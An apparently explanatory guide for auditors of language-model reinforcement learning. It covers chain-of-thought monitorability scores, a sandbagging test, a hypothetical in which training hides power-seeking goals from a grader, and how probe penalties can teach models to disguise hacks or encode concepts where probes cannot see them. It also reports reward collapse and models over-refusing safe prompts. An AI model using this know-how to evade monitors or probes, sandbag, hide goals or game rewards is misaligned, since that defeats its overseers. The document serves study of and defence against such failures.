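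OpenAI ran into a related problem in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. The score seemed to fall late in a large reinforcement-learning run, as it would if the model had begun to hide its reasons. Guan and colleagues attribute the fall to noise. By that stage, the average effect of the intervention had dropped towards zero, but the old procedure kept every problem with a positive measured effect. With 30 samples in each condition, about half the problems will have one by chance. If the true rate is 20% in both conditions, those problems show an average effect of about 8 percentage points. Under the formula, the monitor should then flag about a third of the answers, although the intervention caused none of them.

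OpenAI's new procedure splits the samples for each problem. It uses 60% to decide whether the effect is real, requiring it to exceed 1.96 standard errors, and computes the score on the other 40%. If fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, it reports no score. This happened in the sandbagging test from about step 600 onwards, so the data has a gap where the score had appeared to fall. A gap is better for an auditor than a false alarm, but it isn't evidence that the model remained monitorable.

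Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to a leak. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), models trained on maths problems and formal proofs became much harder to monitor under task reward alone. Adding a reward from the monitor made this worse in all three environments. A fall across an affected stage may therefore have come from ordinary training. A leak may also have lowered a score that held steady, if ordinary training would otherwise have raised it.

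In the OpenAI case, the score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages, and Redwood had no major objection to the metric. The reviewer took this result and the grader comparison together as moderately strong evidence against important damage, mainly because they ruled out a huge, easily measured effect.

### Rerunning the training

The missing comparison requires a rerun, in which the developer returns to a checkpoint from before the affected stage, removes the signal from the grader's input, trains again and compares the two models. OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the monitorability score was unaffected. It didn't rerun training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the only evidence for that model is the grader comparison and the steady monitorability score.

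A single rerun is a noisy comparison because two runs of the same recipe rarely produce the same model. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained small language-model agents on simulated household tasks. Three runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates of 42.9%, 40.7% and 48.6%. If monitorability scores vary as much between seeds, an auditor with one rerun could not distinguish a five-point loss from chance. Several short reruns of the affected stage might be more informative than one complete rerun, though they would miss effects that build up slowly. Neither approach can detect changes in properties of the reasoning that the monitorability tests don't cover.

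### The scenario that OpenAI's evidence did not exclude

Redwood's main reservation is about such a property. In its hypothetical case, GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning mentions misaligned, power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the rollouts that the affected grader scored, and the grader marks down only those rollouts. During training, the model learns not to mention the goals, but its reasoning is otherwise unchanged. The grader comparison would miss an effect this rare. The monitorability score would also stay the same, because none of its tests depends on the model volunteering such goals.

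The share of rollouts involved is

$$0.015\times0.001=0.000015$$

or 1.5 in 100,000. The review prints 1.5 in 10,000, which is the answer for a grader that reacts 1% of the time. That higher rate appears elsewhere in the review as an effect that the grader comparison could have missed, so both figures have a use, but they belong to different scenarios.

What a model learns depends on how many times it meets a reward, so either share, though small, is hard to interpret without the size of the run. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If an average rollout had 10,000 tokens, there would have been a billion rollouts, and 1.5 in 100,000 of them would be 15,000. For comparison, Wang's agents completed only 4,800 attempts in an entire training run, which was enough to ruin some of them. Those models were much smaller and the harmful reward was present throughout,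 so this doesn't show that 15,000 scattered deductions would change GPT-5.4. The true count may also be much lower, because Redwood conservatively assumed that the 1.5% applied to all of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI ran experiments in which it deliberately rewarded various properties of the chain of thought, such as sounding more confident, and found that the training didn't change them. All but one of these experiments applied pressure to more samples than in the training of any released model. Redwood found this compelling for the properties that OpenAI tested. But some properties, perhaps including a habit of occasionally mentioning bad goals, may change faster than others. Redwood's reviewer wanted OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties of that kind.

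The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals, or of something similarly concerning, at about 3%. People or automated monitors would probably have noticed a model that mentioned such goals in one rollout out of a thousand, since they read many of the transcripts. OpenAI staff also told the reviewer that they considered such suppression unlikely, though they couldn't share why. Training also puts little pressure on rare behaviour, and the pressure weakens as the behaviour becomes rarer, because fewer rollouts contain anything to punish.

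If it did happen, monitoring might still serve its most urgent purpose, which is catching plans to do damage. Redwood expects that a model trained this way would still reveal such a plan in its reasoning, because the grader penalized talk about goals but not planning. However, developers would have missed evidence that the model was misaligned, and might have trained later models on its outputs.

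### Does the effect shrink in proportion to the pressure?

This arithmetic assumes that a signal with a ten-thousandth of the influence on reward has about the same effect as one with full influence over a ten-thousandth as many rollouts. Redwood states this assumption and says it knows of no strong evidence against it. For the simplest form of policy gradient, the assumption follows from the formula. Each rollout's contribution to the parameter update is proportional to its advantage. If the advantage is the reward minus an average, making the signal's part of the reward ten times smaller also makes its part of the update ten times smaller. As long as each step is small, the updates add up.

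GRPO breaks this rule because it also divides by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. If eight rollouts all fail and would all earn 0, but the grader deducts 0.001 from one for something in its reasoning, the group's standard deviation is about 0.00033 and that rollout's advantage is −2.65. A deduction of 0.1 would produce exactly the same advantage. If four of the eight had succeeded and earned 1, the standard deviation would have been about 0.5, and a deduction of 0.001 would have changed the advantage by less than 0.002. The same deduction can therefore change the advantage over a thousand times as much when the rollouts would otherwise tie.

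Wang tested this by adding a small reward for correctly predicting what the agent would observe next, with a coefficient of 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. In groups where every attempt failed, the largest advantages ranged from about 7 to 9, with no trend across the coefficients. All three agents' success rates fell to 1% or less because they had learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of doing the task. When Wang kept the coefficient at 0.1 but removed the division by the standard deviation, the agent reached a success rate of 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for training without the extra reward.

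The experiment used small models and a signal that the models could easily control. That control seems to matter, because a random signal with the same variance also hurt performance but didn't cause a collapse. A model can also control what it writes in its reasoning, so the result is relevant to graded chains of thought, though Wang didn't test them.

Noise in the grader's scores reduces the problem in one respect. The division magnifies every small difference in a tied group, including random ones (*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, 2025). If a grader's scores for equally good rollouts already vary by 0.05, a deduction of 0.001 is much smaller than the random differences and produces only a weak push on average. The danger is greatest when scores are coarse and tie often, or when the grader reacts rarely but strongly.

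According to *GDPO* (2026), the training recipes Dr.GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 don't divide by the standard deviation, so an auditor has to read the configuration before scaling an estimate up or down. If the run does divide, the auditor should calculate how much of the spread in each group came from the signal, instead of using the overall standard deviation of reward. This requires logs that store each part of the reward separately for every rollout. Wang's runs recorded only batch averages, which were not enough for the calculation.

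## How a training signal changes an internal state

A penalty on a probe's score can fall because the model writes different text, or because it writes the same text with different activations. If the probe detects hacking, developers want the model to write fewer hacks, not to keep hacking with altered activations. The training code determines which change the gradient favours, and an auditor can work this out from a formula.

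### Two paths from one penalty

Fel and colleagues define the expected penalty for an unwanted concept, which in the notation used so far is

$$\Omega(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mathcal{D},\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\left[C(a)\right],\qquad C(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\rho(s_t)$$

Here sₜ is the reader's score at token t of rollout a. The function ρ turns that score into a nonnegative penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, can make later tokens count less. C(a) is the rollout's total penalty.

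Like average reward, the expected penalty for a question is a sum of probability times cost. If the reader runs on the model being trained, both factors depend on the parameters θ. The product rule then gives one term for the change in probability and one for the change in cost:

$$\nabla_\theta\Omega=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[C(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q)\right]}_{\text{indirect path}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\rho'(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta s_t\right]}_{\text{direct path}}$$

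The indirect path is the ordinary policy gradient, which changes how likely the model is to produce each text. The direct path changes the parameters so that the same text gets a lower score.

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, a hack that scores 2 and an honest answer that scores 0, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The penalty equals the score when the score is positive and is zero otherwise, so the expected penalty is 1. The policy's logit and the hack's activation are treated as separate parameters so that their effects can be examined separately. The logit ℓ starts at 0 and sets the hack's probability to 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)).

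Through the indirect path, the derivative of the expected score with respect to the logit is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. One gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the logit to −0.5 and the hack's probability to about 0.38. The scores stay at 2 for the hack and 0 for the honest answer.

A linear reader scores an activation by how far it lies along one fixed direction. The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to that distance is the hack's probability, 0.5. A gradient step of size 1 through the direct path therefore moves the activation by 0.5 and lowers the hack's score from 2 to 1.5, but the model still hacks half the time.

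The expected penalty falls to about 0.76 through the indirect path and to 0.75 through the direct path, so someone watching only the penalty curve could not tell which path produced the drop. In a real network, the same weights produce both the text and the activations, so a step through either path will affect both.

If the model hacks 99% of the time, the derivative through the indirect path drops to about 0.02, because that path works by comparing texts and few of them are honest. The derivative through the direct path rises to 0.99. In this toy model, when hacking is nearly constant, a penalty with both paths open therefore mostly changes the activations.

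A training recipe can weaken the indirect path further. Fel and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and used a probe to penalise it for opening a forbidden file that contained the target. The penalty gets smaller as the task rewards in a group of rollouts get closer together, and it is zero if they are all equal. This avoids the problem that GRPO can magnify deductions in tied groups. But if every rollout in a group opened the file and solved the puzzle at the first attempt, that group would not train the model to avoid the file.

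### Which model supplies the activations

If the reader runs on the current policy, the training signal can act through both the direct and indirect paths unless the code blocks one. If the reader runs on a frozen copy of the starting model or on a separate model, the score of a given text doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so only the indirect path remains.

Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work of Fel and colleagues, uses probes in this way to reduce hallucination. One probe locates claims in the model's output and another decides whether each claim is a hallucination. The model then writes corrections or retractions, and two more probes grade them to produce the reward. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the method applies its probes to a frozen base model that processes the policy's text, so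 drift in the policy's activations can't distort the reward. All four probes belong in an auditor's inventory, because the two that find and flag claims also influence training by determining which claims the model gets a chance to correct.

A frozen reader is harder to fool through activations, but it computes what the old model would have represented on reading the text, not what the trained model represents. If the trained model acquires an intention that leaves no trace in its text, the frozen reader can't detect it. Fel and colleagues make a related point about a model that screens résumés. An external judge can tell that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether the screener's score depends on it.

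Training can also teach a model to exploit a frozen reader through the text it writes. Fel and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with a reward that came entirely from a harmfulness direction in a frozen copy of each model. A separate term kept the policy close to a teacher, and no gradient passed through the reader into the policy's activations. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, a separate grader rated harmfulness at about 0.01, down from about 0.7 before training. However, the answers to harmful prompts had grown to the length limit and consisted of moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases. The models also answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts in a test of excessive refusal.

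An auditor can't tell from behaviour alone which model produced the score or whether the direct path was open. On Countdown, Fel and colleagues tried a score from the current policy with the direct path open, the same score with the path closed, and a score from a separate frozen model. All three almost eliminated the forbidden file access within about ten updates, but the original probe lost far more accuracy when the direct path was open.

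### How much protection detachment offers

*Detaching* a score tells the training software to treat it as a constant when computing gradients. This removes the direct path, but it doesn't freeze the reader. If the reader runs on the current policy, each update changes the weights that compute the next batch of activations. In the example above, ordinary training on other tasks might shift the hack's score from 2 to 1.8 as a side effect. The penalty for the hack would then be smaller, even though no gradient passed through the score.

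The indirect path can also make a disguised hack more common. If the example includes a third answer, a hack with a plausible excuse in its comments that scores 0.5, and all three answers are equally likely, the average score is about 0.83. Lower scores are better, so one unit step through the indirect path raises the disguised hack's probability from 33% to 36% and the honest answer's to 42%, while the plain hack's falls to 22%. If the task also gives a reward of 1 for either hack and 0 for an honest failure, the net rewards are −1 for the plain hack, 0.5 for the disguised hack and 0 for the honest answer, which makes the disguised hack the best of the three.

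*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that detachment still offers protection. (The "most forbidden technique" is a nickname for training a model against the tools people use to inspect it.) A detached penalty only changes how strongly training reinforces each rollout, so it doesn't teach the model to produce the same rollout with different activations. Evasion then has to come mainly through changes in the text, which people can read. The argument applies to policy-gradient methods whose reward is a single number, which the post says includes all the reinforcement learning widely used for language models.

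One reason to accept this argument is that, at least in principle, we can rotate all of a network's activations and adjust the weights so that every text keeps exactly the same probability. A fixed probe would then return different scores. The indirect path has no term that favours one rotation over another, because none of them changes the probability of any text, whereas the direct path would favour the rotation with the lowest penalty.

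The case against relying on detachment is that reinforcement learning often finds high-reward behaviour without a gradient that points to it. The same post acknowledges that models have learned to evade the monitors that grade chains of thought, even though developers don't send gradients through those either. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in*, guesses that the model would quickly learn to think in ways that don't trigger the probe. Reinforcement learning might even be worse than a direct gradient, because a direct gradient would probably defeat only the one probe, while a learned change in the model's thinking might defeat many.

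As a counterpoint, the commenter also notes that a reward model with a linear output is in effect a probe on the last layer, and that developers have long trained against such models without obvious harm to interpretability. But these reward models are usually separate from the policy, so this experience provides little evidence about training against a probe that runs on the policy itself.

Some evidence suggests that blocking the gradient through a probe doesn't fully protect activations. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded models for evading a probe without passing any gradient through it. About 70% of the drop in detection came from changed text and the rest from changed activations. Their reward also favoured the harmful behaviour that the probe was meant to catch, so no honest answer could earn a high reward. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* suggests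 that this put unusually strong pressure on the probe, but leaves open whether the same would happen on tasks where honest solutions exist but are hard to find.

Both sides can accept the formula but disagree about the cumulative effect of thousands of updates. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in* states that nobody knows how much harder a probe is to break when gradients don't flow through it. A detached score gives auditors reason to examine the text especially closely, but they still need to check the activations. Keeping the run with the highest total reward can select for activations that evade the probe, as can choosing a checkpoint by its probe score.

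### What happens when training blocks a direction

Fel and colleagues also study what happens to a concept when training blocks the direction that encodes it. In their simplest case, a *projection* removes that direction from the activations entirely, as an extremely strong penalty would. The projection stays fixed as training continues.

The model has two linear layers. Its input contains some core features and one unwanted feature, u. The lower layer turns the input into an activation, the projection P removes the direction that encoded u when the intervention began, and an output layer with weights w makes a prediction from what remains. Let W with subscript u be the vector through which the lower layer writes u into the activation. Under gradient descent it changes at the rate

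$$\dot W_u=-(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta u]$$

where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For squared loss, that is just the prediction minus the target.

Pw is the part of the output weights that remains after the projection. It has no component along the removed direction, so the old encoding of u receives no gradient and doesn't change. The other factor, the average of δ times u, measures how much of the remaining error the model could reduce by using u. If u was helping the prediction, this factor becomes nonzero as soon as the projection removes u. A new encoding then immediately starts to grow along a direction that the output layer already uses for the core features. This growth doesn't depend on a remnant of the old encoding, because the right-hand side of the formula doesn't contain one.

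The regrowth can be quick. Suppose u is independent of the core features, has a variance of 1, and has a coefficient of 0.5 in the best prediction. If Pw has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first step restores a coefficient of 0.05. With the output weights held fixed, ten steps would restore about 0.33, or 65% of the original dependence.

If the task gives the model nothing to gain from u, the average of δ times u is zero and nothing regrows. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* makes a similar, more general argument that an intervention has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well, but can be weaker if training has an acceptable alternative. An auditor should therefore check whether the penalised behaviour continued to earn task reward.

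Language models are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a running vector. Fel and colleagues show that much less stays frozen in these networks. If each block ends in a linear map, only the output map of the last block before the projection keeps its old component along the removed direction. Every earlier block receives a training signal to rebuild the concept. Blocks after the projection can also write to the removed direction again, and attention can bring the concept in from another token.

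One response is to refit the projection periodically so that it follows the concept. In an image classifier that had learned to identify birds from their backgrounds, similarly updating the penalised direction every 50 steps kept pace with the regrowth. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from about 85% to 95%.

Frequent refits can also drive the concept into a form that a linear probe can't detect. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with five random seeds. With the projection fixed, a linear probe could recover the unwanted feature perfectly within 100 steps. With a refit every 20 steps, the probe eventually explained only 12% to 27% of the feature's variation just before each refit. Yet the model was still using the feature. Its accuracy immediately after a fresh removal was about 0.79, almost the best possible with the feature and well above the 0.61 possible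 without it.

It did so by storing roughly the product of the unwanted feature and a core feature. A high value of the unwanted feature therefore raises the activation when the core feature is positive and lowers it when the core feature is negative. Across all inputs the two effects cancel, so a linear probe finds no correlation with the unwanted feature. A later block that also receives the core feature can undo the change of sign. When the researchers removed that block, accuracy fell to chance.

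These results give some support to a worry in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in* that retraining a probe every hundred steps or so could produce models that are hard to probe at all, whereas a fresh probe would probably still work after training against a frozen one. A commenter objects that a model whose encoding has so far moved only to other linear directions will probably keep doing that. The toy network is a counterexample to that as a general rule, but it doesn't show how often a probe can safely be retrained. In a separate version with one seed, the encoding was still linear when the probe was refit every 20 steps, and the hidden product took over only when the probe was refit every 10 steps or more often.

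### What to check in the code

An auditor can check the code against a written statement of where gradients flow. For example, *Lifted State Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for training models to correct themselves, describes its rewards, stored scoring features and selected targets as detached. It also uses its ranking loss only to fit the part of the network that produces scores, before the policy updates begin.

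The auditor then looks for calls that stop gradients, such as "detach" in PyTorch or "stop_gradient" in JAX, and checks every place where the score enters the reward or loss. In the coding experiment described at the start, the same probe score went into the reward and directly into the loss, so stopping gradients only in the reward code would still have let them flow through the direct loss term. A test on one stored rollout is more reliable than reading the code alone. The auditor treats the text's probability as a constant, switches off unrelated loss terms, and computes the remaining gradient, which is zero if the score is detached.

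Code for the indirect path commonly multiplies the penalty by the log-probability of the text. If the code doesn't detach the score, the gradient includes an extra term, the log-probability times the gradient of the score. Log-probabilities are negative, so this term pushes the text's score up instead of down.

Internal states can also affect training through the baseline. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trains a probe on the policy's activations to predict the average reward for a prompt, then uses the prediction as the baseline. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only if the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response, so using features of the response would bias the gradient, according to the paper. Suppose two correct answers both earn 1, but the probe's baseline is 0.8 for a confident one and 0.4 for a hesitant one. Their advantages are 0.2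 and 0.6, so training favours hesitation even though no reward function measures it.

The next check is which weights the reader uses. The model that computes the activations and the probe that scores them can be frozen separately, so "frozen reader" is too vague for an audit record. Even "frozen model" can mislead, because Fel and colleagues used a copy of the policy's starting state in their harmfulness experiments but Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model than the policy, in Countdown. One way to check is to score the same text with the reader as it stood at two points in training. If the scores differ, either the reader ran on the current policy or someone updated the probe.

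The refresh schedule should include how often the probe or direction changed and the data used for each refit. Fel and colleagues refitted some of their harmfulness readers after every update, the direction for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) every 10 steps, and the image classifier's direction usually every 100 steps. The auditor needs each saved version of the probe or direction to determine which monitors still count as held out.

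The last check is for tokens that the code excludes from the loss. In the harmfulness experiments, the code excluded any answer token whose activation was more than twice as long as the starting model's median. Training with the direct path open made activations longer and eventually pushed tokens past that limit, so the penalty no longer applied to them. If 100 tokens each carry a penalty of 1 and 40 cross the limit, the total falls to 60 even though no token has improved. The auditor should therefore plot the share of excluded tokens beside the penalty and score those tokens separately.

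## Auditing rewards based on confidence and self-grading

Under a confidence reward, a model can get more reward by becoming more certain, whether or not it becomes more accurate. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained on maths problems with its own certainty as the only reward. Between steps 30 and 80, its average certainty score rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its accuracy on validation problems fell from 73.4% to zero.

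The same kind of reward has also produced large, real gains. The outcome an auditor should expect depends on the reward formula, the starting model, the number of training problems and the length of the run.

### Four formulas

In the formulas below, a is a rollout of T tokens, pₜ(v) is the probability the model gives token v at position t, and Hₜ is the entropy defined earlier.

$$\begin{aligned}
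r_{\text{self-certainty}}(a)&=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)\\
r_{\text{token entropy}}(a)&=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t\\
r_{\text{probability}}(a)&=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(a_t)\\
r_{\text{majority}}(a)&=\mathbf{1}\left[\operatorname{ans}(a)=\operatorname{maj}\right]
\end{aligned}$$

Self-certainty compares the model's probabilities with U, which gives every token in the vocabulary V the same probability. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Written out, it is

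$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\log|V|-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\log p_t(v)$$

This average covers the whole vocabulary, so it depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to tokens it would almost never use. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. A model that gives one token 97% and the others 1% each has a self-certainty of 2.08. A model that gives two tokens 0.05% each and splits the rest evenly between the other two scores higher, at 2.76, although it favors neither of those two. Entropy, which is lower when a model is more confident, ranks the first model as more confident, at 0.17 against 0.70.

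Sequence probability favours short answers. Ten tokens at 95% each have a joint probability of 0.60, while a hundred tokens at 99% each have only 0.37. Some methods instead use the average log-probability per token. This removes that bias but creates another, because a model can raise the average by adding tokens that are easy to predict. The same padding lowers average entropy. If an answer of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 0.5, and the model then repeats itself for 300 tokens at 0.01, the average falls to about 0.13.

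Majority voting compares only final answers and gives a reward of 1 to each rollout whose answer matches the most common one. This works for maths problems with a short answer, but it is harder to apply to code, because two correct programs may have few lines in common.

The first three rewards depend directly on the model's parameters, so unless the code detaches these rewards, gradients flowing through them also make the model more confident in the same text.

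### Why the reward amplifies what the model already prefers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse majority voting as a series of rounds. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the unsupervised kind does without correct answers.) In each round, training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the current one. If the votes stay fixed and training runs until it reaches the optimum, the new policy is

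$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid q)=\frac{\pi_k(a\mid q)\,e^{r_k(a)/\beta}}{Z_k}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A rollout with the majority answer has a reward of 1, so its probability is multiplied by e^(1/β) before the division by Z. Every other rollout has a reward of 0 and only shrinks. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, the odds therefore grow by the same factor in each round:

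$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

This formula doesn't include correctness. Suppose the model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right answer with probability 0.35, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. With β = 1, the odds of the majority answer, which is wrong here, grow by a factor of about 2.72 per round.

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers |
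|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The average reward equals the probability of the majority answer, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.93 while accuracy falls from 35% to 4%. If the right answer had started at 0.40 instead, the reward curve would have been identical and accuracy would have risen to 93%. An auditor who has only the reward curve can't tell these two runs apart.

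He and colleagues' theorem says that p converges to 1 at a geometric rate. In the limit the model always gives its initial majority answer, and the different ways of reaching that answer keep their original relative probabilities. Near the end, the remaining gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round:

$$1-p_{k+1}\approx\left[1-\eta\left(1-e^{-1/\beta}\right)\right](1-p_k)$$

Here η is the fraction of the distance to the optimum that one update covers. The theorem gives the rate as e^(−1/β), but this holds only if η = 1. With η = 1 and β = 1, the gap shrinks to 37% of its previous size in each round. With η = 0.1 and the same β, it shrinks only to 94%.

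The first of the theorem's two assumptions is that the majority answer never changes. He et al. checked this on four maths problems with 1,024 rollouts per step, and the majority answer never changed. Its probability was initially between 7% and 15%, and was at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

Their ordinary runs used only eight rollouts, which makes the vote much less reliable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound for questions with two possible answers. If the model gives the more likely answer with probability ρ, the chance that a vote among m rollouts disagrees with it is at most

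$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

With a 60–40 split, that bound is about one in a billion for 1,024 rollouts but 0.85 for eight, which guarantees almost nothing. An exact calculation for eight rollouts, with ties broken at random, shows that the less likely answer wins the vote 29% of the time. A lucky run of early votes could therefore change which answer wins, although training still pushes towards the initial majority on average.

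The second assumption is that every update makes progress. The theorem's statement requires only that p increases each time, which isn't enough, because p could keep rising from 0.40 towards 0.50 and never pass it. The proof uses the stronger condition that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance.

Each round also resets the KL penalty's reference to the current policy. If the reference stayed fixed at the starting model, the optimum in the example above would stay at 0.64, its value after one round. Fixing the reference is not an easy remedy, though, because practical penalties are tiny. At β = 0.005, the value He and colleagues tried, the multiplier is e^200, and the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

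He and colleagues give a proof sketch, not a full theorem, for rewards based on probability or entropy. Self-certainty doesn't fit the sketch because it doesn't always give a more probable answer a higher reward, as the four-token example suggests.

### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

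The researchers then varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five different rewards. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. With majority voting, training collapsed within 180 steps using 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 using 16, but lasted for the full pass through the data using eight or fewer. More rollouts make the vote more reliable, but they also make training converge faster on whichever answer wins the vote. Even when the researchers combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

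They also trained the model on 25 maths problems one at a time, rewarding the average log-probability of its answers. After training, the model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just became surer of the answer it had started with.

Accuracy rises at first even if training mostly strengthens existing preferences, and part of that gain may come from how the model presents its answers. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a self-certainty reward quickly taught a model to follow instructions about the structure of its response. A grader that looks for the answer in a particular place will count that as higher accuracy.

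Lu and colleagues give another possible explanation in a toy model that has three kinds of answer. A hesitant wrong answer starts with a probability of 80%, a more confident right answer with 19%, and a very confident wrong answer with 1%. Rewarding certainty first moves probability from the hesitant answer to the right one, which peaks at about 52%. The very confident wrong answer then takes over, and the probability of the right answer falls to zero while certainty keeps rising. An auditor who stopped looking at the peak would have concluded that the reward worked. (The gradient in this model never exceeds 0.5, so its size would give no warning.)

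### What to log, and what failure looks like

He and colleagues track two kinds of accuracy during training. *Label accuracy* is the share of problems on which the majority answer, or the most confident response, is correct. *Reward accuracy* is the share of rollouts that receive the same reward a correct answer key would give them. The two can differ a lot. At the start of the worked example, label accuracy is zero because the majority is wrong, but reward accuracy is 25% because the rollouts with other wrong answers correctly receive no reward. By round 3, reward accuracy has fallen to 3%.

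The table sets out the three failure patterns that He and colleagues found and the records that would reveal each one.

| Failure | Rewards that led to it | What to log | What the curves show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | Majority voting, self-certainty | Reward, label accuracy, accuracy on new problems | Reward keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off or begun to fall |
| Very short answers | Sequence probability | Answer length, entropy | Length and entropy fall together |
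| Repetition | Token entropy, average log-probability | Share of repeated phrases, entropy, answer length | Entropy falls as repetition rises, and answers may get longer |

The formula doesn't reliably predict which pattern will appear. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026), all four rewards were averaged over length, which He et al. expected would probably prevent very short answers. Answers still shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while repetition rose from 0.1% to between 1.7% and 3.0%. Training with real tests left answers at about 5,300 tokens.

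When Ghimire and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems for 300 steps with three different confidence rewards, answers grew longer, not shorter, as accuracy dropped. The models trained on entropy repeated themselves, while the one trained on self-certainty added unrelated questions to the end of its answers. An alarm on answer length therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit.

Majority voting can also drive a model to give the same answer to every problem. Auditors can detect this without an answer key by logging how often the most common answer appears across different problems.

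None of these logs can replace labels. Ghimire and colleagues found almost no correlation between the confidence rewards and true accuracy during training, and concluded that stability is fundamentally hard to monitor without labels. But an audit needs far fewer labels than training does. With 400 labelled problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point drop.

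The auditor should also read some of the failed responses. When Ghimire and colleagues replaced the confidence reward with scores from a separate model that checks reasoning steps, measured accuracy suddenly dropped again. This time, the model had stopped putting its final answer in the box where the accuracy checker looked for it. The model had failed to follow instructions, but that doesn't show that its mathematics got worse.

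An auditor can also test whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, by sampling answers from checkpoints before and after training and calculating the AUROC of the confidence score as a detector of correct answers. Jin and colleagues used an equivalent measure, a correlation equal to twice the AUROC minus 1. They found that training on self-certainty had raised the scores of both correct and incorrect programs, so the two groups' scores overlapped more than in a model trained with real tests. If the AUROC has fallen, the confidence score is less reliable than before for deciding which answers to trust.

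### The Model Collapse Step

Some models withstand majority-vote training much longer than others. He et al. measure how long a model lasts with the *Model Collapse Step*, the first training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. By then, nearly all rollouts agree on a wrong answer and earn full reward for it.

The number of steps a model trains before collapsing has been proposed as a way to choose which model to train by ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on correct answers. With settings that speed up collapse, they lasted 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The measurements took 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on correct answers.

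An auditor can use the measure to estimate how far a production run continued past the point where its starting model would be expected to collapse. If a developer trained with majority voting for 800 steps, and a rerun from the same starting model with the same settings collapses at step 300, the auditor has strong reason to suspect the final checkpoint. The settings have to match because He and colleagues found that faster settings change the number of steps before collapse, though they roughly preserve the ranking of models. A larger model can also be less stable, as Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

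Measuring reward accuracy requires labels for at least a sample of the problems, because the measure is defined by comparison with an answer key. He et al. say that it requires no correct answers, but that is true only of the training.

### Where these rewards have helped

The best evidence in favour of these rewards comes from small datasets. He et al. trained on subsets of different sizes for 600 steps each, and the model collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

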